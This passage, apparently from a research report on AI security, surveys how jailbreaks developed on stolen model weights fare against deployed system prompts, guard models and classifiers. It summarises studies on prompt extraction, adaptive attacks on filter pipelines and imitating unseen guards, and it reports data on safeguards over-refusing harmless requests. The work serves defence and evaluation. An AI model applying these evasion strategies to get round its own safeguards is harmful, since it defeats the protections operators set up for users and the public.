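Ordinary retraining changes a model's weaknesses only by accident, but two groups have tried to change them deliberately. Tan and colleagues propose that an operator who builds on a public model should first reorder and rescale its weights according to a secret key. The scrambled model gives exactly the same answers as the original, but after fine-tuning it should share fewer weaknesses with the public model. In their tests, the defence cut the new attack's average success on the fine-tuned models from 76 to 26 per cent, a much larger drop than any safety training achieved. Performance changed little: accuracy on maths problems was 29.3 per cent with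 the defence and 28.3 per cent without it, while the share of valid code on one task fell from 83 to 80 per cent.

An attacker who guessed keys at random, with ten tries per ancestor at about 12 processor-hours each, reached 30 per cent on average with the best guess. Tan and colleagues concede that someone with the protected weights could closely approximate the key. This is a serious weakness against theft, because the thief takes the protected weights. The operator would have to go back to an earlier version, scramble it with a new key and repeat the fine-tuning. Scrambling the finished model again would not help, because it would answer every jailbreak just as before.

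It is also unclear why the defence works so well. Reordering a network's units shouldn't affect what it computes after ordinary training, so the rescaling presumably accounts for most of the benefit. Independent researchers should probably reproduce the result before any operator relies on it.

The idea of responding to a theft by deploying a deliberately different model is older than the current chatbots. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Post-breach Recovery* for image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as types of skin lesion. Someone with a classifier's weights can alter a picture imperceptibly so that the program puts it in the wrong category. To counter this, the operator trains several versions of the classifier, adding different hidden data to each, so that all of them handle normal pictures well but draw the boundaries between categories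 in slightly different places. After a theft, the operator replaces the stolen version with another and adds a filter that checks whether an incoming picture fits the stolen version suspiciously well, which would suggest that someone had tuned the picture on that version.

In tests on tasks that included face recognition and cancer classification, an operator could recover in this way from 7 to 10 successive thefts before attacks got through at a reasonable rate. Seven attacks designed against the scheme typically lowered that number by less than one. The filter is part of the wrapper, though, so these results don't show the effect of changing the weights alone. Earlier methods that train a set of models so that attacks on one fail against the others offer a better comparison. When Shan and colleagues adapted these methods to the same task, the operator could recover from fewer than one theft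 on average. Making the models different was not enough, and the scheme's success seems to depend on the filter having information about the stolen models.

The scheme assumes that the operator notices the theft, that the thief can send only a limited number of queries to the replacement, and that no similar model is available elsewhere. The last assumption fails for language models, because some jailbreaks transfer well from unrelated open-weight models. A filter of this kind might catch a jailbreak that an automatic search had tuned closely to the stolen copy, but it would have much less evidence for detecting a plain-English jailbreak that worked on many models and fitted none of them unusually well.

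## Experiments that change only the system prompt

Even if the operator has never retrained the model, a jailbreak that works on the bare copy may fail on the live service because a system prompt precedes it. The system prompt may contain instructions to refuse harmful requests, which make attacks harder in general. Or the jailbreak may be so closely fitted to an empty context that almost any preceding text would break it, even text about cookery. An attacker who learns the system prompt can fix the second problem by testing and adjusting the jailbreak with that prompt in place, but still has to overcome the instructions.

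### Replaying jailbreaks under other prompts

*Is the System Message Really Important for Jailbreaks in Large Language Models?* (2024) reports an early experiment that kept the weights and jailbreaks fixed and changed only the system prompt. It tested seven models from 2023 under three conditions: no system message, a short message describing the model as a helpful, respectful and honest assistant, and a long message forbidding harmful, dangerous and illegal content. For each model and condition, the researchers produced 300 jailbreaks using a program that varies known ones and needs only black-box access. They then replayed each set under the other two conditions.

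The table gives success rates in per cent. "None → long", for example, means that the researchers developed the jailbreaks without a system message and replayed them under the long one.

| Model | None → short | None → long | Long → none | Long → short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16.7 | 13.6 | 91.0 | 83.6 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 31.0 | 7.0 | 36.3 | 34.3 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 91.7 | 32.7 | 67.7 | 97.0 |
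| Llama 2 7B | 99.3 | 76.0 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.3 | 26.7 | 48.3 | 66.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 91.0 | 85.7 | 94.0 | 91.7 |
| Vicuna 13B | 95.0 | 93.7 | 95.7 | 97.7 |

On Llama 2 7B chat, the jailbreaks developed without a system message succeeded 100 per cent of the time in that condition and 7 per cent of the time under the long system message. If a thief had developed them on a bare copy of the model, 93 of every 100 would have failed against a deployed system that added only that one paragraph of text, with no filter or retraining. On Vicuna 7B, the same paragraph stopped only about 14 in 100.

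This spread suggests that a system prompt works only as far as the model acts on it, and models differ greatly in this. Training on human preferences doesn't fully explain the difference. GPT-3.5 and the two Llama chat models had such training and the other four did not, yet the long message had a slightly larger effect on the plain Llama 2 13B than on its chat version. A model without that training may, however, have failed to answer for other reasons, such as wandering off the subject. A rate measured on one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another company's service.

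The results also depend on the attack. Safety instructions made much less difference to the attack that Tan and colleagues designed to survive fine-tuning.

### Instructions or a poor fit

The jailbreaks developed under the long message help to separate the two explanations. Removing that message also removed the instructions to refuse, so the jailbreaks should have kept working. On GPT-3.5, 91 per cent did, but on Llama 2 7B chat only 36 per cent did. Safety instructions can't explain the failures on Llama, because none were left. Most of the Llama jailbreaks seem to have depended on the context in which the researchers developed them.

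Some of the loss may be due to chance, however, because chat models usually choose their words with some randomness. A jailbreak that worked once may fail the next time under the same conditions. If the 100 per cent starting figure comes from the original search rather than a second run, it overstates how reliable the jailbreaks were. The same doubt applies to a further test, in which the researchers reworded each message but kept its meaning and approximate length. Of the jailbreaks developed under the original long message, 29 per cent worked under the reworded one on Llama 2 7B chat, 68 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 96 per cent on Vicuna 7B. Either the exact wording matters a great deal on some models, or many of the jailbreaks were unreliable to begin with.

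A system message sometimes made jailbreaks more successful. On Llama 2 13B chat, the jailbreaks developed under the long message succeeded 97 per cent of the time under the short message and 68 per cent with no message. (These figures follow the paper's results table; its prose attributes them to the jailbreaks developed without a message.) The short message includes a request to be helpful, which may have encouraged the model to comply.

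A thief without the deployed system prompt might partly make up for its absence by developing jailbreaks with one bland sentence in its place. On all three models with preference training, jailbreaks developed under the short message did better against the long message than those developed with no system message. The success rate rose from 14 to 38 per cent on GPT-3.5, from 33 to 57 per cent on Llama 2 13B chat, and from 7 to 14 per cent on Llama 2 7B chat. Results on the other four models were mixed.

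The researchers also searched automatically for better system messages, repeatedly keeping and varying those that let the fewest jailbreaks succeed. The best messages reduced the success rate to about 1 per cent on GPT-3.5 and zero on Llama 2 13B chat, but 65 per cent of jailbreaks still succeeded on Vicuna 7B. These figures probably make the defence look better than it is, because the jailbreaks did not adapt to the new messages and the search scored messages only on how few jailbreaks succeeded. A message that made the model refuse every request would have had a perfect score.

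*Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (2025) also found that the system prompt influenced how well both attacks and defences worked, so it used one fixed prompt for each model. Vicuna's was a polite sentence or two about a helpful assistant, and Llama 2's was a long warning against harmful content. A fixed prompt is reasonable for comparing two attacks on the same model, but comparing attack success rates between the two models also compares their system prompts. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) goes further and treats a single small Google model under 100 different system prompts as 100 different targets.

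### Prompts unrelated to safety

If a poor fit can defeat a jailbreak, system prompts that don't mention safety should also change success rates. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested this on seven open-weight models released between 2023 and 2024. They used three established attacks that require different levels of access:

- PAIR needs only black-box access and uses a second language model to rewrite requests.
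- LAA also needs the probabilities that the target assigns to its next words.
- AutoDAN needs white-box access.

Park and colleagues prepared each attack for 50 harmful requests without a system prompt. They then sent the same texts to the same model under five system prompts, each describing one personality trait from a standard scheme in psychology, such as openness or conscientiousness. The models always chose the most likely next word, which removed the random variation that makes the 2024 results harder to interpret. Without a jailbreak, no harmful request succeeded under any of the prompts.

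Each cell in the table shows the success rate in per cent without a system prompt, followed in brackets by the lowest and highest rates under the five personality prompts.

| Model | PAIR | LAA | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4 (0–8) | 2 (10–58) | 16 (16–18) |
| Llama 2 13B | 0 (0–14) | 14 (6–38) | 0 (0–10) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 (4–6) | 88 (72–84) | 0 (0–0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 (2–12) | 90 (38–86) | 54 (2–58) |
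| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 (12–18) | 92 (90–96) | 86 (76–90) |
| Mistral 7B | 16 (12–26) | 98 (92–100) | 8 (8–20) |
| Vicuna 7B | 36 (26–40) | 96 (94–98) | 82 (82–86) |

The largest increase was on Llama 2 7B, where the conscientiousness prompt raised LAA's success rate from 2 to 58 per cent. The two largest decreases were on Llama 3.1 8B, where the extraversion prompt reduced LAA's success rate from 90 to 38 per cent and the agreeableness prompt reduced AutoDAN's from 54 to 2 per cent. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality prompt made the attack more successful than it was with no prompt, even though Park and colleagues had prepared the attack for the no-prompt condition.

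Adding a system prompt can therefore make the bare model more likely to comply with an attack. A jailbreak that the thief discards because it fails on the stolen copy might work on the live service.

No personality trait made models consistently safer or less safe. Prompting for conscientiousness made the LAA attack far more successful on Llama 2 7B but made no difference to the AutoDAN attack on the same model. Testing only without a system prompt can also hide large differences between models. Without one, LAA succeeded on 88 per cent of requests to Llama 3 8B and 90 per cent to Llama 3.1 8B, but only Llama 3.1 8B became much more resistant under some of the prompts.

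Companies rarely tell their chatbots to have personality traits such as neuroticism, so Park and colleagues repeated LAA on the two Llama 2 models with 15 ordinary role prompts from a collection that users share online. On the 13B model, the success rate was 14 per cent without a prompt, and with one it ranged from 4 per cent for a performance engineer to 64 per cent for a philosophy tutor. On the 7B model, every role raised the rate, and the creative writing coach raised it from 2 to 86 per cent.

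The most dramatic figures need some caution. On two other sets of harmful requests, the success rate against Llama 2 7B stayed at zero under every personality prompt, although Park and colleagues used a cruder method of judging those answers. The effect on the original 50 requests held on the full list of 520, where the conscientiousness prompt raised the success rate from 1.5 to 54 per cent. But it depended partly on the lack of randomness in the model's answers. With a more typical setting, LAA succeeded on 20 per cent of requests with no system prompt, and the differences between prompts narrowed.

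Park and colleagues also examined the internal states of Llama 2 13B just before it wrote the first word of its answer. A simple classifier trained on these states distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with a score of about 0.97, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Under the system prompts that made attacks more successful, the states lay further towards the side that the classifier associated with success. This fits the idea that the system prompt changes how the model processes the jailbreak before it begins to answer. It doesn't prove that these states cause the model to comply, and Park and colleagues don't claim that it does.

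All these models are small by current standards, and the newest dates from 2024. A current frontier model may follow its system prompt more closely, which could make safety instructions more effective and irrelevant text less disruptive. An operator could test this by trying the same jailbreaks on its model with its own system prompt and with a few alternatives.

### Keeping the prompt secret

Some of a system prompt's protection comes from attacks fitting it poorly, and that part lasts only while attackers don't know the prompt. Some operators make their prompts public. xAI has published the prompt for its chatbot Grok, according to *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and the prompts of the coding assistants Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are in their open source code. Researchers have also recovered hidden system prompts from frontier systems.

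Attempts to extract a system prompt usually recover a paraphrase. Zheng and colleagues report some success on all 41 commercial models they tested, but only one recovery was verbatim. Of the recoveries, 29 per cent were detailed descriptions, and 68 per cent contained little more than the model's identity and some general principles.

The accuracy of most of these recoveries is also hard to judge. Where the true prompt was unknown, the researchers checked whether repeated attempts gave similar results, but a model might answer consistently simply because its training taught it to describe itself in a certain way. 11 of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer. The evidence is stronger for five deployed assistants, where the researchers compared the recovered prompts with reference prompts. The average similarity was 0.70, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning.

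Telling a model to keep its instructions secret does little to prevent their extraction. In controlled tests on four frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, Zheng and colleagues measured an average similarity between the extracted and original prompts of 0.72 with no protection and 0.68 with a simple instruction not to reveal the prompt. Adding a long description of known extraction tactics reduced it to 0.59, still enough for an attacker to recover much of the content.

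More careful wording can do better. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) collected 46 system prompts containing confidential details that seven models refused to disclose when asked directly, but often revealed when asked indirectly. The researchers then had a reasoning model rewrite each prompt, adding explicit confidentiality rules and stating that they override the user's wishes. For the kind of indirect request that leaked most overall, the rewriting cut the leakage rate, which counts partial disclosures, from 74 to 11 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 98 to 67 on GPT-4.1 mini and from 96 to 76 on Llama 3 8B.

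Sahu and colleagues measured system prompt leakage but not resistance to jailbreaks. Rewording alone can change how often jailbreaks succeed, so an operator who rewrites a prompt to keep it secret should test both.

Another approach is to detect attempts to extract the prompt. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe a detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* that looks for suspicious single requests and for series of related requests within a session. They tested it in front of four open-weight models against two attacks that adjust their requests after each reply. These attacks recovered between 73 and 95 per cent of the prompts exactly without a defence, and at most 1 per cent with the detector. In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary traffic, the detector wrongly flagged no more than 3.4 per cent of harmless requests.

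This is a strong result against a single outsider, but Nayan and colleagues do not claim to have eliminated leakage, and they exclude attackers who have the model's weights or spread their requests over several accounts. A thief with a stolen copy has the weights, and could practise extraction offline on their own prompts before sending anything to the service. The prompt also has to stay secret from every user, since one person who recovers it can post it for everyone else.

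### Adding the prompt to the stolen copy

A thief who obtains the exact system prompt can run the stolen copy with it. If the live weights haven't changed, the prompt no longer makes the copy behave differently from the main model on the live service. The thief can then test every jailbreak under the real instructions and send only those that work to the live service, where the filters are the main remaining obstacle. On a developer interface, where customers can supply their own system prompt, the operator's prompt may be absent, so the thief may have nothing to recover.

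Knowing the prompt may be more useful for choosing jailbreaks than for developing them. Park and colleagues reran LAA, this time preparing it with each personality prompt in place, and it did no better overall than when they had prepared it without one. About 80 per cent of the resulting texts were identical either way, so this attack, at its default settings, hardly adjusted to the prompt. An attack that searches more extensively might gain more from having the prompt. Someone using LAA would still benefit from knowing the prompt, because the success rate on Llama 2 7B depended heavily on which one was in place.

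A replica with a paraphrased system prompt would be less exact but probably still useful. Park and colleagues wrote ten paraphrases of each personality prompt and repeated the LAA attack on Llama 2 13B. The five traits kept the same order, with the highest success rate for openness and the lowest for agreeableness, but the average rates were 6 to 17 points higher than with the original wording. A thief with a good paraphrase could therefore learn roughly how the hidden prompt affects an attack, but not whether a particular jailbreak will work.

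Even an exact copy of the system prompt doesn't reproduce the live model's full input. Earlier turns of the conversation, stored information about the user and web search results may also come before the request. The thief would have to recreate these too, along with the operator's setting for randomness.

Safety instructions may still stop jailbreaks after the prompt leaks, because they don't depend on secrecy. Some prompts prime the model to refuse for this purpose, and researchers have tested one as part of a seven-layer stack. The operator can also make the thief's replica out of date by replacing the leaked prompt, which is far quicker than retraining a model. But Park and colleagues' results show that a new prompt can make old jailbreaks either more or less successful, so the operator would need to test it against known jailbreaks before using it.

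## Laboratory tests of filters and guard models

A thief who has the main model and its system prompt still lacks the filters and guard models. Measuring what these add is difficult because when a guarded system refuses a request, the main model might have refused the request without them. Published tests usually report only the total of the guard's blocks and the model's own refusals.

### Credit for a refusal

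Anyone who runs the whole system can tell the guard's blocks from the main model's own refusals without further experiments. When the guard blocks a request, the software returns a fixed message and never passes the request to the main model, so no refusal is counted twice. *0%, 45%, or 99%* identifies blocks by that exact message and uses a language model to recognise the main model's refusals.

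The researchers put WildGuard, a text-only guard model, in front of InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, two open-weight models that accept text and images. They tested each combination of model and attack with 100 harmful requests. The guard's share of the refusals depended almost entirely on the text it received.

| What the guard read | Guard blocks per 100 | Model refusals per 100 | Guard's share of refusals |
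|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All the refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The researchers produced the 99 per cent figure by showing the guard the plain request while the model received the disguised one. That result can't occur in a deployed system, because real attackers don't supply a plain version. When the guard was also given the disguised request, the main model accounted for more of the refusals than the guard did.

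The share of requests a guard blocks also overstates the protection it adds, because some of those requests would have failed anyway. This is the overlap between weights and wrapper from the four-cell comparison. With disguised requests, the guard blocked 28 to 30 in every 100, but the attack success rate was only 9 to 20 points lower than with no guard, and one of the four drops could have been chance. Roughly a third to two thirds of the blocks therefore stopped an attack that would have worked. When the guard could read the plain requests, it appeared to lower the success rate by 38 to 59 points, three to six times its real benefit.

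A useless guard can look effective in tests if the main model refuses most harmful requests itself. When the harmful requests were in images, InternVL3-8B refused 91 of 100 with a text-only guard and all 100 with a guard that also reads images. The text-only guard blocked none of the requests, so all 91 refusals came from the main model, while the image-reading guard blocked 99. The difference between the guards was clearer with Pixtral-12B, which answers such requests much more readily. Attacks on it succeeded 60 per cent of the time with no guard, 59 and 61 per cent with two text-only guards, and 2 per cent with the image-reading one.

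Testers can easily create the misleading 99 per cent setting by accident, because test software often stores the plain request next to the disguised one or doesn't distinguish between them. The researchers also found this hazard in other groups' released code, but the only result they could show to be inflated was one of their own. That result was for a defence that re-checks answers using a description of any attached image. On one Gemini model, the defence seemed to cut attack success by 63 points, but the cut was only 3 points when the defence read what the attacker had sent.

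### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured safeguards one at a time and then together. Their main target was Vicuna 7B, a 2023 model that refuses relatively little by itself. They chose a weak model deliberately, because nobody can compare how safeguards fail if attacks almost never succeed. The seven safeguards were:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable, such as gibberish;
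- an anomaly filter, a simpler statistical check for odd-looking text;
- a guard model with 8 billion weights, which checks both requests and answers;
- an activation probe that reads an early layer of the main model;
- an activation probe that reads a middle layer;
- a system prompt that primes the model to refuse;
- an aggregator, which gives the model several slightly garbled copies of a request and returns an answer of whichever kind, refusal or compliance, is more common.

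The guard model was slightly larger than the model it protected, a generous arrangement for the defender.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran two automated attacks that took account of the safeguard in place, each three times on 100 harmful requests. The search attack started from jailbreaks that already worked on the bare model and tried a median of 720 candidate texts per request. The rewriting attack used a second language model to rephrase the request and tried only 24. They also replayed one set of jailbreaks developed on the bare model, unchanged, against each safeguard, as a thief who knew nothing about the safeguard would. The table gives success rates in per cent.

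| Safeguard | Bare-model jailbreaks, replayed | Search attack | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 74 | 22 |
| Likelihood filter | 76 | 72 | 24 |
| Anomaly filter | 74 | 74 | 24 |
| Early-layer probe | 76 | 75 | 21 |
| Middle-layer probe | 75 | 73 | 21 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 68 | 75 | 7 |
| Aggregator | 54 | 65 | 19 |
| Guard model | 1 | 3 | 19 |

If an operator had added only this guard model to Vicuna, almost every jailbreak from a stolen copy would have failed, with no change to the weights. The guard also remained effective when the search attack adapted to it. It did little to stop the rewriting attack, though, and let through 19 per cent of that attack's attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the other 81 per cent failed, but 78 per cent failed with no safeguard at all. The rewriting attack had a thirtieth of the search attack's budget, so a larger budget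 doesn't explain why it did better against the guard. It seems to have produced requests that the guard classified as harmless, whereas the guard classified the search attack's texts as jailbreaks.

Five of the other six safeguards, including the refusal-priming prompt, had no measurable effect on the search attack. But the prompt did help in two other tests. It cut the rewriting attack's success rate from 22 to 7 per cent, more than any other safeguard did. It also cut the search attack's success rate from 15 to 5 per cent on Llama 2 7B chat, the model on which Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the experiment.

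The likelihood filter's performance also depends on the attacker, to an extreme degree. It blocked all 100 requests that carried a ready-made string of gibberish and none of the 100 jailbreaks that the search attack had written in fluent sentences. If a thief's jailbreaks contain gibberish, as those from automatic searches such as GCG often do, this filter, which takes little compute, might block all of them.

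A thief who lacks the operator's activation probes may still be able to develop jailbreaks that get past them. The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, but it blocked hardly any of the jailbreaks developed on the bare model, even though nobody had tuned them to evade it. On Llama 2, it blocked 64 per cent of the jailbreaks in a shared test set, but this made little difference because most of the blocked ones would have failed anyway. This was a simple probe, and a better one might do more.

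The guard model provided nearly all of the seven safeguards' protection against the search attack. The attack's success rate was 2.3 per cent against all seven combined and 3 per cent against the guard model alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the other six together, the success rate was 57 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the best of them alone.

Small differences in these results are uncertain because an automatic grader decided which attacks had succeeded. One author read 618 of the answers, mostly doubtful cases, and counted 494 successes where the automatic graders had counted 402. Errors of that size can't explain the gap between 74 and 3 per cent, but they could easily account for a difference of a few percentage points between two weak safeguards.

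### Easy requests and shared blind spots

Two safeguards that let through the same harmful requests may share a blind spot, or those requests may be the ones the main model answers most readily, in which case any two safeguards would seem to fail together. Whether a second layer is worth adding depends on which explanation is right, because a shared blind spot could be fixed by pairing the first layer with a different safeguard.

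Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for this by running the search attack repeatedly with no safeguard. The sets of requests on which two such runs succeeded had an average correlation of 0.62. Among pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, at most 0.026 above that average. The three estimates behind the average differed by up to 0.094, so an excess of 0.026 is well within that variation.

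Adjusting for how often each request had succeeded against the bare model removed 71 per cent of the average correlation between safeguards on Vicuna, but only 34 per cent on Llama 2. Most of the apparent shared weakness on Vicuna therefore arose because some requests succeed more easily than others. The safeguards still don't fail independently, but the experiment gives no reason to think that any particular pair is a bad combination.

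The method works only when safeguards fail fairly often. The guard model stopped so much of the search attack that too few failures remained for a comparison. On Llama 2, where the search attack succeeded on only 15 per cent of requests to the bare model, the comparison between pairs failed completely.

Even that 15 per cent understates Llama 2's weakness. When the search attack worked against the aggregator, the texts it found also succeeded on 42 per cent of requests to the bare model. An attacker who practises against a safeguard may therefore find stronger jailbreaks for the model itself.

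Both targets are 2023 models with 7 billion weights, and each attack consisted of a single message. A current frontier model refuses far more by itself, and its operator can run a better guard. The ranking of the seven safeguards differed between the two attacks and probably won't hold for such a system.

### A pipeline that stopped a standard attack

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a system closer to those that companies deploy. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, built a pipeline inspired by Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, with an input filter and an output filter around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from 2025. Both filters were copies of a smaller general-purpose model, Gemma 2 9B, given instructions and a few worked examples of what to block. These filters did better than the specialised open-weight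 guard models the researchers tried, including one Google had made from the same Gemma model.

A standard attack that ignored the filters never succeeded on a set of unambiguously harmful requests, even with up to 40 attempts at each. An attacker who adapted to the pipeline succeeded on 71 per cent of the same requests. That attacker could only send queries, but could see which part of the pipeline had stopped each one. The preparation took 507 hours on a high-end AI processor, which is well within the means of a criminal group.

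The researchers also prepared an attack against the filters of a substitute pipeline, then used it on the real one. The substitute's filters used a different public model and much simpler instructions. The attack succeeded on 33 per cent of requests after only 15 hours of computing, with at most 40 queries to the target per request. Operators would struggle to notice so few queries.

Of these results, the 33 per cent success rate best matches the situation of a thief who has the main model but has to guess at the filters. The test was still easier than a real attack would be. The researchers picked their best attempts by checking them separately against the target's filters, which a thief couldn't do. Nobody was monitoring the account, and the output filter checked the answer only once it was complete. The researchers expect the attack to fail against a filter that checks the answer as it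 appears.

Other features of the test favoured the defender. McKenzie and colleagues set the filters strictly enough to refuse 15 per cent of harmless requests, a rate they call impractically high for most uses. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer received the highest possible harmfulness rating. They also attacked the main model with the standard method, whereas a thief could use white-box access to find a better one. The test therefore shows that an attacker can prepare against unseen filters, but its 33 per cent success rate is a poor estimate of how often this would work on a commercial service.

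The filters did make attacks harder, because the changes needed to get past them weakened the attack's effect on the model. On the unguarded model, the adapted attack did worse than the standard one.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike, so that attackers can't work on one component at a time. When they wrote, Anthropic's developer interface for Claude Opus 4 revealed which component had blocked a query. But uniform wording may not be enough. *0%, 45%, or 99%* cites work by Hackett and Garraghan (2026), who distinguished between guard blocks and model refusals from outside the system with a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

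Defences also often do well in their first tests but badly against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Stand-ins for an unseen guard

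To prepare in this way, a thief could use a published guard model in place of the missing one, or train a substitute. Some evidence from image classifiers suggests that even a rough stand-in helps. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested nine attacks that alter pictures imperceptibly, using 181 classifiers, some of which had defences against such changes. The attacker prepared each altered picture on one classifier, the stand-in, and then used it against others. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost on average on two standard collections of pictures. The ranges cover three defended stand-ins of different strength.

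| Target | Pictures | Undefended stand-in | Defended stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 7.2–9.0 |
| Defended | ImageNet | 1.7 | 3.4–4.4 |
| Undefended | CIFAR-10 | 71.4 | 14.7–22.2 |
| Undefended | ImageNet | 33.2 | 5.4–8.2 |

Attacks worked best when the stand-in and the target were either both defended or both undefended. When the stand-in was defended, its degree of robustness made little difference. If this carries over to language models, a thief would do better to practise with some guard in place, even a mediocre one, than on the bare copy. But the tests used classifiers hardened against tiny changes to pictures, not chat models behind a separate filter, and even the better-prepared attacks reduced the defended targets' accuracy by no more than 9 percentage points on average. The result supports the general idea but gives very little indication of how much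 a thief would gain.

Fenaux and colleagues also calculated that hiding whether a classifier has a defence gains the defender at most about one percentage point of accuracy, and nothing in 7 of 18 cases. AI companies can hide only what kind of filters they use, since everyone assumes that their services have them.

Attackers can also learn how a deployed system filters requests and responses by sending it queries. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that they trained a model to closely imitate the filtering of three commercial chat systems for less than $85 in access fees. The imitation copies the whole system's behaviour, so it mixes the guard's blocks with the main model's refusals. This would be less of a problem for someone who had stolen the main model, because they could use their copy to see which refusals come from it.

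An operator can make stand-ins less useful. McKenzie and colleagues advise companies not to publish their guard models or closely related models, and not to offer their guards as a separate moderation service. They also suggest training guards on private data or starting from a model that isn't public. If a company uses a well-known open-weight guard instead, the thief can download that exact guard and have white-box access to it as well as to the stolen model.

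### The price in false refusals

A filter can stop every attack by refusing every request, so a low attack success rate means little without the false refusal rate. Lowering one usually raises the other, and *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) proposed this trade-off as a general rule.

The seven-layer stack also led Vicuna to refuse most harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested it on 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. Vicuna alone refused 8 of them. It refused 26 with the guard model, 39 with the refusal-priming prompt, and 83 with all seven safeguards. The full stack refused 57 more harmless requests than Vicuna with only the guard model, and it offered no measurable extra protection against the search attack.

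When the safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, so an operator might have expected the stack to refuse 60. The stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards, the priming prompt and the aggregator, change how the model answers instead of only letting requests through or blocking them, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The stack also refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless requests. Llama 2 refused half of the 100 requests even without safeguards, and with the stack it refused every request in both sets.

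These test requests are harder to classify than ordinary traffic, because researchers write or select them to resemble harmful ones. The choice of test set can change the result greatly. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe to block 1 per cent of a collection of general instructions, but it then blocked 26 per cent of the harmless counterparts.

*0%, 45%, or 99%* reports a similar gap. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests sent as plain text. The reported differences imply that it also blocked about 13 of 100 ordinary harmless requests and about 78 of 100 harmless requests selected to look suspicious. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of the harmful requests, but only about 1 of the ordinary harmless requests and 10 of the suspicious-looking ones. Which guard is better depends on how much harm a missed request could do and how many customers ask about sensitive subjects.

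Newer guards may have improved on this. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its guard wrongly flagged 4 per cent of a set of harmless requests containing alarming words, such as a question about how not to "bomb" a school test. The developers measured this themselves on a different test set, and the result doesn't show how well the guard would work against an attacker who adapts.

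Better engineering can reduce these errors but can't always eliminate them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers policies for which no algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rules. It proves that if a model can produce any text, a filter that blocks everything such a policy forbids must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. The proof doesn't show how often a filter would err in practice, and some policies can be enforced exactly.

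In practice, the rarity of harmful requests limits how strict a filter can be. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests stops about 100 of them for every harmful one it catches. At the 15 per cent rate that McKenzie and colleagues allowed, it would stop about 1,500.

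## Red-teaming of the safeguards that companies deploy

The laboratory tests put filters around fairly small open-weight models, and a large company can afford better filters and a model that refuses more on its own. AI companies can also test the same closed model with and without its wrapper. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done this for a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers, now in its second generation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has spent years attacking the safeguards of several companies, with their cooperation.

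### Classifiers trained from written rules

The "constitution" in the name is a list of rules in ordinary language about which content to allow and which to block. In the example that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives, the rules permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic turns the rules into classifiers in three steps:

1. Claude writes a large number of example requests and answers, some permitted by the rules and some forbidden.
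2. Anthropic varies the examples by translating them into other languages and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples, adding a fixed set of harmless requests from a contractor to reduce false refusals.

If a new kind of attack appears, the company can revise the rules, generate new training examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model's weights. A stolen copy of the main model would still match the deployed model, but the classifiers around the deployed model would have changed.

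Anthropic tested the first generation of its classifiers with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreaks, some designed to get past classifiers. The jailbreaks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4 per cent of the time when the classifiers were added. This is the clearest evidence so far that a company's safeguards can stop most attacks that work on the model alone. But the jailbreaks were a fixed set, and nobody revised them after seeing which ones failed.

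The refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference that could have been due to chance. The classifiers also required 23.7 per cent more computing.

In a longer test of an earlier prototype, a bug-bounty programme offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months, and none of them found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so this result and the later version's low refusal rate can't be credited to the same system.

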